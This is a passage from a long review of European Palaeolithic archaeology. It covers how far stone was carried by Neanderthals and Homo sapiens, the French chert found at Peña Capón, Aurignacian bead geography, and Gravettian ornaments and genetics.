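| *Homo sapiens* in tropical and subtropical Africa | About 200 km |
| Neanderthals | About 300 km |
| *Homo sapiens* at high latitudes | About 400 km |

Both distances for *Homo sapiens* matched the extent of a whole tribe's territory in the same kind of environment. The Neanderthal distance was longer than the African one but shorter than the one for *Homo sapiens* at the same latitudes. Pearce and Moutsiou conclude that Neanderthals also had tribes, but substantially smaller ones. They suggest that *Homo sapiens* in cold regions met distant members of the tribe less often and therefore needed ornaments and figurines to maintain their ties.

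If a tribe's territory is roughly as wide as its longest stone transfer, its area varies with the square of that distance. With maximum transfers of 300 km for Neanderthals and 400 km for *Homo sapiens*, a Neanderthal tribe's territory would have been about 56% as large. At the same population density, it would have held about 840 people when a *Homo sapiens* tribe had 1,500. But each maximum depends on the farthest find for that population, so a single new piece of obsidian from 400 km away at a Neanderthal site would remove the difference.

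The longest transfer also depends on geography and on how many sites archaeologists have studied. Obsidian occurs in only a few parts of Europe, and archaeologists can find it 400 km from a volcano only if there are sites at that distance and the stone from them has been tested. The population with more excavated sites will tend to have the longer maximum, even if both behaved in the same way. And if obsidian passed from one tribe to the next through exchange, the longest transfer would be a poor guide to where any tribe's territory ended.

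### Five pieces of French stone in central Spain

Peña Capón is in the foothills north-east of Madrid. Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues examined 1,041 stone artefacts from layers dating to between about 26,200 and 22,200 years ago. One was an unfinished laurel leaf, a thin, leaf-shaped point typical of the Solutrean. Its mottled brown chert looked unlike any stone known in Iberia, but closely resembled a jasper-like chert from the western edge of the Massif Central that Solutrean people in southwestern France often used.

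The team then compared this piece and 17 other jasper-like artefacts from the shelter with 135 geological samples, some from the French formation and some from a jasper formation in the upper Tagus basin, much closer to Peña Capón. They also tested six artefacts from three Solutrean sites in southwestern France. The instrument measured 30 elements. Boron, silicon, aluminium and rubidium varied most between the sources, so the team used those four to tell the sources apart.

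They first used linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of measurements that best separates known groups, and placed each artefact on the same plot. Most of the Peña Capón pieces were in or near the Spanish group, but five were close to the French one. The team checked this by plotting element ratios against each other. Four of the five, including the laurel leaf, were again among the French samples, and one of the four was almost identical in composition to an artefact from Laugerie-Haute, a rock shelter in the Dordogne. The fifth was far from both groups, so its source is doubtful.

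| What happened to the five pieces | Number |
|---|---|
| Chemistry firmly matches the French formation | 4 |
| Chemistry is an outlier | 1 |
| Excavators found them in dated layers | 3 |
| Excavators found them on the surface | 2 |

At least two of the three dated pieces must be among the firm matches. Three of the four firm matches fit outcrops near Excideuil in the Dordogne, and the fourth came either from there or from Mauprévoir, farther north.

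The chemical evidence is strong, but the team compared the jasper-like pieces with only two formations, so they could not have identified a third that nobody had sampled. This is hardly a concern for the laurel leaf, which resembles the French stone in both appearance and chemistry. It is more of a concern for two of the other firm matches, which look noticeably different from the French samples. Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues take this difference as a warning about visual identification. Without the chemistry, they would probably have assigned those pieces to the Spanish formation or to none. Similar mistakes at Champ Grand could have made the estimated distances too long or too short.

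The reported distances are 620 km to the nearer French outcrops and 672 km to Mauprévoir, slightly longer than the straight-line distances of roughly 600 and 650 km. Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues call this the longest confirmed transfer of a knapped stone in Palaeolithic Europe. Even the straight-line distances are about two and a half times the distance at Champ Grand.

### Could one band have fetched it?

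Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues used a computer model that allows for distance and slope to find the easiest route, and estimated that a return journey would take 284 hours, or 35.6 eight-hour days. Such estimates are much less exact than they look. Vaissié applied three ways of weighing slopes to one site in the Massif Central, with the same walking speed in each. In some directions, the estimated distance a person could cover in a given time was 40% to 70% shorter under one method than under another. Snow, soft ground and heavy loads can also slow people down. But no reasonable correction would make a journey to the Dordogne short enough to be an ordinary foraging trip.

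The team also drew a boundary around the sources of all the stone in one layer, level 2b, which enclosed 88,995 square kilometres. No known hunter-gatherer band covers anything close to that area. Among recent groups, even the wide-ranging Inuit of Baffin Island used only about 25,000 square kilometres in a year. The team therefore concludes that the people at Peña Capón must have obtained the most distant stone from others.

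However, the two areas measure different things. The Inuit figure covers one group in one year, while the stone in level 2b built up over a much longer time and may have come from many groups. The larger area also depends heavily on one small flake, the only French piece in that layer. The team's model places its source at Mauprévoir, but only two of the five pieces have any chemical link to Mauprévoir. One of those is the outlier, and the other may come from the Dordogne. Using the nearer outcrops would reduce the area, but it would still be far larger than any band's yearly range.

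These figures rule out one band visiting both central Spain and the Dordogne every year, but not a single traveller. Someone who went to live with another group would have needed to make the journey only once. The team estimates it at about 18 days of walking, and the traveller could have stopped with hosts for months along the way, as the Ju/'hoansi did with their partners. The team also points out that the French stone was not the best material for toolmaking at the site. That is a good argument against a special expedition to get it, but not against a traveller bringing it, because people who move to another group take the tools they already have.

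Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues prefer down-the-line exchange as the explanation. Using Whallon's estimates of how much land a band needed, they calculate that the stone in level 2b would have crossed the territories of at least six neighbouring maximal bands. The calculation illustrates how the exchange could have worked but is not evidence of six actual bands, and they accept that nobody can know how many times the stone changed hands.

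If the stone passed from neighbour to neighbour, as they propose, it should turn up at sites between the Dordogne and Peña Capón, in larger amounts closer to France. Too few sites are known along the way to test this. Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of research in inland Spain and expect new excavations to fill it. They may be right, but the best evidence for a chain of exchange is still missing.

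They also suggest that scattered bands may have gathered near Peña Capón in certain seasons. This would explain why stone from so many places ended up there. It would also weaken the case for down-the-line exchange, because visitors could have brought the stone themselves.

Chert from the Duero and Ebro basins may be better evidence of regular contact than the French stone. Most of the site's chert came from sources that people could visit and return from in one or two days, but a return journey to the Duero and Ebro sources took about nine to ten and a half days. Chert from these basins appears in every Solutrean layer and in the layer just before them, and makes up between 2.6% and 18.5% of the stone examined. People must have brought or received it repeatedly over some 3,200 years. Only one piece of French stone appears in each of three layers that span about 1,400 years, and none appears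 in the uppermost layer of the same phase, from which the team examined 327 artefacts. The team describes a network "sustained for at least ~1400 years", but the three pieces could equally have come from three separate episodes centuries apart.

### Were the pieces gifts?

Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues suggest that people exchanged the French pieces as symbolic gifts, to strengthen ties between distant groups that might need each other's help. They base this mainly on the laurel leaf. Nobody had finished it or used it as a weapon or knife, and wear on both faces suggests that someone carried it around after shaping it. Its colour and texture would have looked foreign in central Spain. Some recent foragers, including the Ju/'hoansi, also gave hunting weapons as presents.

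The evidence is compatible with a gift, but an unfinished point is also a convenient spare. A toolmaker could carry a roughly shaped piece and finish it when an old point broke. Such a piece is lighter than a block of raw stone and less fragile than a finished point. The Neanderthals of Champ Grand carried their tools partly as reserves of stone, and nobody has proposed that those tools were symbolic.

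The other four pieces fit the gift explanation less well. They are a small flake, a retouched flake fragment, another fragment, and a flake that came off while someone was thinning a larger tool. These are mostly the sort of waste left from making or repairing tools. If someone thinned a French tool at the shelter and then took it away, they were treating it as equipment. They may still have received it as a gift, since the Ju/'hoansi also used the arrows they were given. But several of the pieces do not look unusual beside the Spanish jaspers, so a foreign appearance can't explain why people would have valued them. Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues extend the symbolic meaning of the laurel leaf to all the French stone on weak evidence.

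Art and tools provide some independent evidence that ideas also travelled between the two regions. Some images in El Reno cave, 9 km from Peña Capón, strongly resemble cave art in the Dordogne and Charente, and Solutrean people on both sides of the Pyrenees made similar tools. Shared ancestry could also explain these similarities, but together with the French stone they make complete isolation very unlikely.

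Calling the network a safety net requires a further inference. The dates of the French pieces partly overlap with Heinrich Stadial 2, a severe cold episode, so some contact apparently continued in hard times. But a family in central Spain could hardly have relied on people in the Dordogne for food. If the stone did pass through six or more groups, the useful partners would have been the nearest ones, and the chert from the Duero and Ebro is a better guide to where those partners lived.

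### Distance, quantity and research effort

The two periods differ most obviously in maximum distance. The table gives approximate straight-line distances so that walking routes do not inflate some of them.

| Site | Inhabitants | Farthest source | Amount of distant stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champ Grand, France | Neanderthals | 240 km | 568 pieces from all distant sources, under 1% of the total |
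| El Castillo, Spain | Neanderthals | 235 km | 7 pieces from the farthest source |
| Mezmaiskaya, Russia | Neanderthals | 250 km | 0.1% of the artefacts |
| Peña Capón, Spain | *Homo sapiens* | 600–650 km | 5 pieces from France, 4 of them firmly matched |

Until 2026, the longest accepted transfers in Europe were much closer to each other, at about 250 km for Neanderthals and 300 km for Upper Palaeolithic people. In new research, Slimak and Giraud looked beyond the usual sources and raised the Neanderthal record in western Europe from about 100 km to 240 km. A team with members in Spain, France and Portugal studied Peña Capón and raised the Upper Palaeolithic record from about 300 km to over 600 km. Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues point out that archaeologists usually sample outcrops near their site and have little contact with specialists in distant regions. Their own team collected 606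 samples from 42 outcrops, but might still have missed the link to France if one piece had not looked so odd.

Neanderthal collections may contain similar surprises. At El Castillo, Herrero-Alonso and colleagues could not identify the source of 72 of the 262 pieces of flint and similar stone they examined, all of which came from a trench of 3 square metres. Older collections can also be misleading. Excavators who worked in the same Neanderthal deposits between 1910 and 1914 were selective, and flint makes up 60% of the stone they kept but only 3% to 10% in the layers of the modern trench. They did not keep small pieces, which are often all that remains of a tool from far away.

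So far, little evidence suggests that very distant stone was common in either period. It makes up a tiny share of the total at all four sites in the table. Archaeologists have reported more long transfers from the Upper Palaeolithic, but none of these surveys adjusts for the number of sites and the effort spent on each, as a fair count would have to.

The difference in quantity is the most convincing because it does not depend on a few extreme finds. People living near Champ Grand in the Upper Palaeolithic made most of their tools from flint that Neanderthals had brought there only in small amounts, and the records from Moravia and the Auvergne show a similar change. To obtain so much distant stone, people must have travelled or traded more regularly, or planned their journeys around it. Possible reasons include better connections and a greater need for good flint.

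Peña Capón and the two later sites on the Loire all date from long after the Neanderthals disappeared, so they aren't evidence that *Homo sapiens* had wider networks when it met the Neanderthals. A better test would compare stone from late Neanderthals and the first *Homo sapiens* in one region, using the same reference samples and chemical methods for both. El Castillo has layers from before, during and after the change from Neanderthals to *Homo sapiens*, though archaeologists disagree about who made the tools in the middle layers.

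## Aurignacian beads and seashells as maps of contact

Good flint was useful enough to carry regardless of who lived near its source. Beads had no such practical use, so they may be a better guide to whom people knew or wanted to resemble. Vanhaeren and d'Errico (2006), in *Aurignacian ethno-linguistic geography of Europe revealed by personal ornaments*, compared beads from 98 sites and argued that regional differences among them reflect peoples with different languages. Later work supports the regional differences but not the claim about peoples and languages.

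### Why archaeologists read beads as signs of belonging

Two toolmakers can arrive at the same scraper shape without ever meeting, because the tool's function limits its form. A bead only has to hang from a string or sit on a garment, so its maker is free to choose the material, shape and colour, and other people see the result. D'Errico and Vanhaeren (2015), in *Upper Palaeolithic Mortuary Practices*, point out that many traditional societies regard beadwork as a strong sign of identity that distinguishes them from their neighbours. Beads that show age, sex or rank can also distinguish a community unintentionally, because the rules for wearing them are specific to that community.

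Aurignacian people clearly chose which animals' teeth to make into ornaments. At Castanet, a rock shelter in the Dordogne, and Brassempouy, a cave farther south-west, most of the food remains come from reindeer, horses and bovids (wild cattle or bison). Yet White and Normand report in *Early and Archaic Aurignacian Personal Ornaments from Isturitz Cave* that nobody at either site made early Aurignacian ornaments from these animals' teeth. Across Europe, the most widespread ornaments were the canines of red deer and foxes, according to *Multivariate analyses of Aurignacian and Gravettian personal ornaments support cultural continuity* (d'Errico, Baker and colleagues, 2025).

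Researchers have counted 148 types of Aurignacian ornament in Europe, of which 67 are shells, 26 are teeth and 55 are other materials, mostly ivory. A shell type is usually a single species, a tooth type is defined by the animal and the tooth's position in the jaw, and a carved bead type is defined by material, outline and method of attachment. Much of the design therefore came from nature, as Stiner notes in *"Standardization" in Upper Paleolithic ornaments*. Two people could each have pierced a fox canine without knowing of each other, but they are less likely to have independently carved the same form, such as the Aurignacian basket-shaped bead.

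### Seashells far from the sea

Some seashells can be traced to one coast because their species lives nowhere else. *Homalopoma sanguineum* is a red snail, about 4 mm high, found only in the Mediterranean. Alvarez Fernández's *Ejemplares perforados del gasteropodo Homalopoma sanguineum durante el Paleolítico superior* lists four Aurignacian sites in France and Italy where people wore its shells. The distances below are measured in a straight line from today's coast.

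| Site | Distance from the Mediterranean | *Homalopoma* shells |
|---|---|---|
| Riparo Mochi, north-west Italy | On the coast | About 130 |
| Fumane, north-east Italy | About 110 km | About 350 |
| Castanet, Dordogne | About 260 km | 12 |
| Blanchard, Dordogne | About 260 km | 3 |

The Fumane figure comes from *Marine and Freshwater Shell Exploitation in the Early Upper Paleolithic* (Peresani and Forte, 2019), which re-examined more than 800 seashells of many species from the cave. Nearly all were too small to be worth eating, and people had pierced 56% of the complete ones. Radiocarbon dates on some of the shells match the layers they came from, so people collected them from the beaches of their time, not from fossil beds. When the oldest Aurignacian layer there began to form, about 41,000 years ago, sea level was some 70 m lower and much of the northern Adriatic was dry land, so the nearest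 beach was farther away than it is now. The shells may have come from either side of Italy.

The Dordogne shells are more surprising, because today's Atlantic coast is closer to those sites than the Mediterranean is. But they are poor evidence of regular contact. The 12 shells from Castanet seem to have formed a single necklace, with holes worn smooth by long use, and one traveller could have brought it.

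Amber is easier to trace to the wrong source than a shell whose species lives on only one coast. Archaeologists once considered a Baltic origin for the amber at Isturitz, a cave in the western Pyrenees, but White and Normand report that laboratory tests on seven pieces ruled this out. The amber matches an outcrop south of Dax, in the same part of France.

### Fourteen sets of sites

Vanhaeren and d'Errico recorded which of 157 bead types occurred at each of the 98 sites. They used seriation, which reorders a table's rows and columns until sites with similar beads are next to each other. They also used correspondence analysis, which plots similar sites close together, and mapping software. The sites formed fourteen sets, each from one part of Europe. The order of the sets ran anticlockwise on the map, from the northern plains through western and southern Europe to the eastern Alps.

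Sites in northern Europe shared no bead types with sites in the Rhône valley, Italy, Greece and Austria. Each of these two groups had some types of its own and shared others with the sites between them on the arc, in western France, southern France and Spain.

Vanhaeren and d'Errico concluded in 2006 that neither date nor the availability of materials explained the pattern. Fashions change gradually over time as well as over distance, which is why archaeologists often use seriation to put graves in order of date. The arc might therefore have run from older sites to younger ones. People might also have worn whatever they could find nearby. In 2015 Vanhaeren and d'Errico wrote, more cautiously, that these two factors did not "solely" explain the pattern.

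Availability probably explains part of the regional variation in ornaments, since nearly half the types are shells. Peresani and Forte compared Fumane with other Aurignacian sites and placed it under the influence of a "Southern European ethno-linguistic group", but people in northern Italy would have worn mostly Mediterranean shells whatever language they spoke. Carved beads are a better test of taste. D'Errico and colleagues found that these also differ by region, with one group of sites around the Mediterranean and another along the Atlantic side of Europe and north of the Alps, so people in different regions did have different tastes.

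The inference from taste to language depends mainly on living peoples, whose ornaments often follow ethnic and linguistic lines. D'Errico's 2011 handbook article, as summarised in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, argues more generally that a bead can indicate someone's social position only to people who know the code, and that such codes require a shared symbolic language. This is a reasonable argument that Aurignacian people could speak, but it does not show that each region had its own language, because people who speak the same language may dress differently and neighbours who speak different ones may dress alike.

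### Missing beads and mixed layers

White and Normand reject continental surveys of this kind because so many of the collections come from early excavations. At some sites in south-western France, excavators were still using dry sieves with holes of at least 5 mm in the 1980s. Early excavations missed more than 90% of the small objects that modern wet sieving through a 1.5 mm mesh recovers. If excavators have a one-in-ten chance of finding each bead, they have a 59% chance of missing a type entirely when the site contains five examples.

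Early excavators also mixed layers, so a single collection may cover several thousand years and hide changes in what people wore. In the older Early Aurignacian layers at Isturitz, people mostly wore bovid teeth. In the later ones they preferred fox, deer and human teeth, although bovids were just as common among the food remains. At Brassempouy, 60 km away, nobody wore bovid teeth. If archaeologists combined all the layers at Isturitz, the difference between the two caves would look like one of regional custom, when part of it could be due to date.

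White and Normand say these changes invalidate the claim of stable regional differences, though in their conclusion they say only that the changes considerably complicate it. The evidence better supports the milder verdict. Missing beads would make regions look more different than they were, but random losses would be unlikely to arrange the sites in an arc around Europe. Mixed dates are a more serious problem, because people may have occupied some regions mainly early in the Aurignacian and others mainly late. One well-excavated cave can't show how much this affected the other sites.

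White and Normand accept that neighbouring groups could differ. People at Isturitz and Brassempouy also made small stone blades in partly different ways at similar dates, which White and Normand attribute to separate territories. They mainly object to the idea that ethnic groups kept the same ornaments for more than 10,000 years.

*Cultural Implications of Uniformity in Ornament Assemblages* reports that four kinds of shell dominated the ornaments at Franchthi Cave in Greece from the start of the Upper Palaeolithic to the end of the Mesolithic, the last period of hunting and gathering in Europe. The ornaments from before the Aurignacian, from the Aurignacian and from the Gravettian are alike in both type and frequency. If those traditions belonged to different peoples, archaeologists cannot tell them apart by the beads at Franchthi.

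### Gradual change without borders

Neighbours may also resemble each other simply because they meet more often than people who live far apart. If ten bands live in a line and each invents a bead that spreads to the three nearest bands on either side, bands 1 and 10 will have no bead in common, while bands 4 to 7 will share beads with both. This line has no borders, yet it produces the same pattern that Vanhaeren and d'Errico found across Europe. An abrupt change in beads between nearby sites of the same date would be evidence of a border.

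Population geneticists call this gradual effect isolation by distance. D'Errico and colleagues acknowledge that the 2006 study did not test for it. They also describe a 2015 study, by a team that included Vanhaeren and d'Errico, which simulated groups whose interactions either did or did not depend on cultural similarity. That team concluded that archaeologists could not use Aurignacian ornaments to identify ethnic groups.

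In 2025, d'Errico and colleagues compared how much the beads at different sites differed with how far apart the sites were. For each pair of sites, they divided the number of bead types found at both by the number found at either, a measure called the Jaccard index. Two sites with seven types each, the Aurignacian average, score 0.27 if they share three. Across Europe, the correlation between distance and difference in beads was only 0.04, too weak to distinguish from chance. But sites up to about 300 km apart were more alike than average, and those more than about 800 km apart were less alike.

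Straight-line distance therefore explains very little of the variation. This doesn't strengthen the case for ethnic groups, because fourteen compact groups with their own beads should also have made nearby sites more alike than distant ones. Uneven collections may have hidden a stronger relationship. If excavators find 20 types at one site and only two of the same 20 at its neighbour, the pair scores 0.1, even if people wore identical beads at both. Straight lines may also be the wrong measure. Austria and the northern plains are at opposite ends of the arc, even though Austria is much closer to the plains than to Spain. If fashions spread mainly around the arc, distance along it might predict the differences better.

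Another test grouped Aurignacian and Gravettian sites by their beads, ignoring location and date. It produced two clusters rather than fourteen. The smaller cluster contained fourteen Aurignacian sites and one Gravettian site, most of which had more than ten bead types and many seashells. This split partly separates large collections from small ones.

D'Errico and colleagues now say that ornaments probably reflected a mix of regional traditions, social roles and personal expression, which may or may not have matched wider groups. They do not assume that Upper Palaeolithic people had ethnic groups like those of farming or state societies. However, Baker, Rigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence from personal ornaments suggest nine distinct cultural groups*, found differences in Gravettian ornaments that distance alone could not explain.

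A list of types also leaves out how people arranged their beads. Recent groups often share bead types with their neighbours but combine them differently, so two Aurignacian peoples could have looked distinct while leaving behind the same types. Burials would preserve the arrangement, but archaeologists have found almost none from the Aurignacian.

### Objects, designs or people

When the same type of bead turns up at two sites, someone may have traded it, copied the design or moved from one place to the other. Manufacturing waste can help distinguish these possibilities. *Early Upper Palaeolithic marine mollusc exploitation at Riparo Bombrini* (Gazzo, Cristiani and colleagues, 2025) reports that people at this site on the Italian coast both ate shellfish and made shell beads. Finished beads could have gone inland from such places. But Rigaud (2022) describes 377 shell objects, most of them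 unworked, from Rochereil, a much later site in the Dordogne more than 200 km from the sea. People carried these raw shells inland and could have made them into ornaments of their own design.

Basket-shaped beads at Isturitz may have arrived ready-made. White and Normand report about twenty of these beads and fragments, but only one unfinished bead and no manufacturing waste. At Castanet, about 260 km away, waste and unfinished pieces are as common as finished beads. Most of the Isturitz beads are ivory or bone, as in the Dordogne, even though the Pyrenees have talc outcrops. By contrast, people at Brassempouy made about half of their beads from soft stone. White and Normand therefore ask whether the Isturitz beads came from farther north, but they warn that they excavated only a small area, so the waste may lie elsewhere in the cave.

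Even if the beads came from the north, two groups need not have exchanged them. Animal remains suggest that people lived at Castanet in winter and at Isturitz in summer. The same people could have made beads in the Dordogne and worn them to the Pyrenees a few months later. White and Normand call their model of seasonal movement "extremely fragile", because nobody can show that people used the sites in the same years or even the same centuries.

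Copying is harder to demonstrate. Six small tubular bird-bone beads from Isturitz have fine grooves around them, and excavators found identical ones at Les Cottés in western France. The likeness suggests some connection, but a visitor could have left the beads, or people at both sites could have inherited the design from common ancestors.

### How far the networks reached

Rogers (2018), in *Human-Material Interaction in the Aurignacian of Europe*, classified seashells by shape instead of species and linked sites that shared at least three shapes. The resulting network showed the Dordogne as an important centre for the circulation of shells. That may be right, but archaeologists have worked there intensively since the 1860s, and regions with more finds tend to have more links.

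D'Errico and colleagues also built a network, linking sites with a Jaccard score above 0.2. About 5% of the possible links exist. Linked sites are 988 km apart on average and 4,717 km apart at most. These distances don't measure how far away people's acquaintances lived, because people at opposite ends of Europe could have inherited a bead type from the same early settlers or independently chosen the same common teeth and shells.

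The greater similarity within about 300 km is a better guide to how far people regularly shared fashions. Gravettian ornaments remained similar over a much longer distance, roughly 1,000 km. Archaeologists need to know the population density to convert the 300 km into a number of people. At one person per 100 square kilometres, an area 300 km across would have held about 700 people, enough for at most four maximal bands by Wobst's lowest estimate of 175 people each.

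The shells at Fumane matter for the comparison with Neanderthals because the oldest date from around the time Neanderthals disappeared. Archaeologists have reported an ochre-stained fossil seashell from the cave's Neanderthal layers, but nothing like the hundreds of pierced shells in the layers above. The contrast is less clear elsewhere. *The oldest shell jewelry workshop in Western Europe*, published by Popular Archaeology, describes shell beads from Saint-Césaire in western France that are older than the Aurignacian. They belong to the Châtelperronian, which may have been the work of Neanderthals. A lack of beads doesn't show a lack of distant contacts either, since the flint Neanderthals used at Champ Grand came from about as far away as the Mediterranean shells found in the Dordogne.

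## The Gravettian and how uniform it was from France to the Russian Plain

Between about 34,000 and 24,000 years ago, people from the Atlantic to the River Don made similar stone points, carved similar figures of women and buried some of their dead with beads and red pigment. The Dordogne is about 2,900 km from Kostenki, a group of sites on the Don in western Russia. Nobody could have kept in touch directly over that distance, so archaeologists who take the similarities as signs of contact infer a chain of connected groups across Europe.

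### Points, figurines and graves

The Gravettian takes its name from La Gravette, a site in the Dordogne. Its typical tool is the backed point, a narrow blade with one edge deliberately blunted, probably to fit it to a shaft. The design is simple enough that toolmakers could have invented it more than once. Toolkits also varied. At Kostenki, archaeologists distinguish at least four kinds from the later part of the period, two that resemble western toolkits and two that have no western counterpart.

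The figurines are harder to explain as coincidence. The most famous one, from Willendorf on the Danube in Austria, is 11 cm high and about 30,000 years old. It shows a faceless woman with heavy breasts, a protruding belly and an elaborate headdress or hairstyle. Weber, Lukeneder and colleagues (2022), in *The microstructure and the origin of the Venus from Willendorf*, place it in a naturalistic type that extends from Lespugue in southwestern France to Kostenki. They cite a comparison of 30 stylistic traits in 27 figurines, in which the Willendorf figure grouped with several from western Russia. Volkova (2024) likens a double chalk figurine from Khotylevo 2, in Russia, to reliefs carved on rock in western Europe.

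Other types were regional. According to Weber and colleagues, the figurine types of Renancourt in northern France, the Mediterranean and Mal'ta in Siberia are each found only in their own area. Even within one type, carvers did not follow a fixed model. Belyaeva (2022), in *Female Figurines of the Kostenki Type*, measured 15 figures from Willendorf and three Russian sites. Some heads were too large for the body and others too small, while those of the large Avdeevo figures were in proportion.

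Dates are another difficulty. The Willendorf figure is slightly older than those from France and eastern Europe, and many French and Italian figurines can't be dated because nobody recorded the layer they came from. A map of all the figurines therefore can't show where the fashion began.

The Willendorf figurine provides some evidence of travel. It is made of oolitic limestone, a rock of tiny round grains, which does not occur near Willendorf. Weber and colleagues scanned the figurine with X-rays, measured the grains and compared their sizes with those in samples from France to Ukraine. Shell fragments inside the stone ruled out the younger limestones of the nearby Vienna Basin. Samples from Sega di Ala, near Lake Garda in northern Italy, were indistinguishable from the figurine, and the next best match, from eastern Ukraine, was clearly worse.

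Lake Garda is about 440 km from Willendorf in a straight line, but a simulated route around the Alps is roughly 930 km long. An unsampled outcrop elsewhere might match the stone equally well. If the Italian source is right, the stone came from the south, even though the figure most resembles carvings far to the east. Someone may have carried a block to Austria and carved it there, or brought the finished figure. The figure is small enough that one traveller could easily have done either.

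Burials were less uniform than the figurines. *Richness and diversity of burial rituals in the Gravettian period* (Coste and Giacobini, 2025) counts 81 people in graves at 24 sites, from Wales to Siberia. That is about one person for every 120 years of the period, so the graves are a tiny sample of the dead. In Italy, mourners often decorated the head with small Mediterranean shells and red deer canines, and one person at Cavillon, on the Ligurian coast, had about 300 shells. At Krems-Wachtberg in Austria, one grave contained 53 ivory beads. Southwestern France had its own funeral ritual, and several of the dead there had no surviving ornaments.

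### Nine groups of ornaments

In *Evidence from personal ornaments suggest nine distinct cultural groups*, Baker and colleagues recorded which of 134 ornament types occurred at 112 Gravettian sites. They sorted the sites by seriation, as Vanhaeren and d'Errico had done for the Aurignacian. World Archaeology's *Identifying cultural groups in Gravettian Europe* (2024) reports that people in the west preferred red deer canines and people in the east fox canines, although both animals lived all over Europe. People in the east also favoured white materials such as ivory, while those south of the Alps chose brightly coloured shells and stones.

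Six of the nine groups come from occupation sites, where people lived, and three come from burials. Baker and colleagues analysed the two separately, so the nine groups need not represent nine peoples. The same community could appear in one group through beads it lost at camp and in another through beads it put in graves.

The burial groups are much more distinct. They account for 53% of the variation in ornaments between burials, compared with 14% for the groups of occupation sites. Any groups based on the beads will explain some of the variation in those beads, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone. Baker and colleagues also tried three standard clustering methods, which all divided the occupation sites more cleanly than the six proposed groups did, but divided the burials little or no better than the three proposed groups.

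Baker told Scientific American (*Ancient Jewelry Shows Ice Age Europe Had 9 Distinct Cultures*, 2024) that cultural differences "crystallize better around things like funerary rites". This is plausible, since mourners may follow strict rules, while a camp accumulates whatever its residents and visitors drop. But the burial groups, one in the east and two in Italy, also differ in date, so part of the contrast between them could be a change of fashion over thousands of years. Date seems to matter less at the occupation sites. Among those that Baker and colleagues could assign to an early, middle or late phase, phase explained 5.5% of the variation and regional group 15%.

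Baker and colleagues tested whether distance alone could explain the differences in beads between sites. They used a Mantel test, which measures how closely the differences between pairs of sites follow the distances between them, and compared the results with five simulations of 111 sites and 135 types of bead.

| Simulated groups | Mantel score |
|---|---|
| No differences in beads or location | −0.01 |
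| Different beads, but sites mixed across the map | −0.01 |
| Separate regions, but the same beads | −0.02 |
| Slightly overlapping regions and partly shared beads | 0.13 |
| Separate regions and entirely different beads | 0.35 |

The real occupation sites scored about as high as the simulation with overlapping regions, and the burials scored about as high as the simulation with entirely separate groups. Baker and colleagues concluded that distance was not the main cause of the pattern.

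The simulations support a weaker conclusion because they do not rule out a population without borders. In every simulation with regional differences, those differences came from three groups with their own sets of beads. None included fashions that changed gradually from band to band, although such change could also explain the Aurignacian pattern.

The ornament collections are also small, with an average of four types per site. In 2025, d'Errico, Baker and others added 33 Gravettian sites and burials to the list and removed 17. They found a correlation of only 0.05 between the distance separating sites on the revised list and the difference in their ornaments. The most common carved ornaments, including drop-shaped ivory pendants and tubular bone beads, turned up in different regions with no clear pattern. People evidently shared some designs widely but kept local preferences for particular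 teeth and shells.

### Two populations with a shared style

Until 2023, all the published Gravettian genomes came from central and southern Europe and seemed to belong to a single population. *Palaeogenomics of Upper Palaeolithic to Neolithic European hunter-gatherers* (Posth, Yu and colleagues, 2023) added genomes from France and Spain. Its main test compares how many genetic variants a person shares only with one possible relative and how many only with another. The two counts should be about the same if the person is equally related to both.

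Gravettian people differed genetically between west and east. People from Fournol and two other French sites, and from two caves in northeastern Spain, were genetically closer to a person who lived in Belgium 35,000 years ago, in Aurignacian times, than to the people buried at Sunghir in Russia. People from Dolní Věstonice and Pavlov in Moravia, Krems-Wachtberg in Austria, and Paglicci and Ostuni in southern Italy were closer to the people at Sunghir than to the person from Belgium. Posth and colleagues call these two groups the Fournol and Věstonice clusters.

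Western Gravettian people were therefore largely descended from a population that was already in western Europe before the Gravettian. They still made backed points and female figurines, so the style can't have spread only by eastern people replacing western ones. Ideas must have passed between the two populations, in one direction or both.

Burial customs seem to have spread less easily. Posth and colleagues report that the remains of people in the Fournol cluster were found in caves, sometimes with human-made marks on the bones, while people in the Věstonice cluster were buried with ornaments, grave goods and ochre. This comparison covers only people with sequenced DNA. Some western graves were richer, and Coste and Giacobini illustrate ivory pendants from Cro-Magnon in the Dordogne.

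The two populations were never entirely separate. The Věstonice cluster had formed from a mixture of eastern and western lineages, and six people who lived at Goyet in Belgium about 27,000 years ago had ancestry from both clusters. Posth and colleagues inferred that eastern ancestry reached Belgium late in the Gravettian.

A genome published in October 2026 suggests that some eastern ancestry reached western Europe much earlier. Gelabert and colleagues sequenced the genome of a woman who lived about 30,000 years ago at Isturitz, in the western Pyrenees. Most of her ancestry was western, but part came from a lineage close to the ancestors of the Věstonice people. If the two lineages mixed only once, they did so between about 32,500 and 31,500 years ago, early in the western Gravettian. A person from Ormesson, near Paris, shows a similar but statistically weaker sign of eastern ancestry.

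Gelabert and colleagues also consider whether this ancestry was already present among earlier people in southwestern Europe, none of whom has a sequenced genome. They think this less likely, because the ancestry is missing from earlier people in Belgium and disappears from the southwestern samples after 30,000 years ago. If they are right, at least a few easterners or their children had reached the Pyrenees at about the time Gravettian tools were spreading there. A small number of newcomers could have taught many locals. Migrants would then have brought Gravettian ideas to the west, but the ideas would have spread well beyond the migrants' descendants.

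Groups based on ornaments do not always match the genetic clusters. People buried in Italy and Moravia belong to the same cluster but wore different ornaments. Baker and colleagues also separate northern from southern Italy, although Coste and Giacobini see many similarities and a shared tradition between the two. In France and Belgium, people with different ancestry had similar ornaments, according to Archaeology's *Europe's Prehistoric Jewelry Reflects Nine Possible Cultures* (2024). World Archaeology reports three more ornament groups in areas with little genetic data. There are only about 25 Gravettian genomes for almost 10,000 years, so some of these mismatches may disappear as the sample grows. The mismatch between Italy and Moravia is unlikely to disappear, because both regions have ornaments and DNA from the same burials.

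### Stone from Bavaria and the Upper Rhine

Transported stone is more direct evidence of contact than style is, if archaeologists have identified its source correctly. In the Swabian Jura, a range of hills in southwestern Germany, they had identified sources mostly by eye. They reported chert from eastern Bavaria, about 150 km away, and from the Freiburg basin near the Upper Rhine, about 200 km away.

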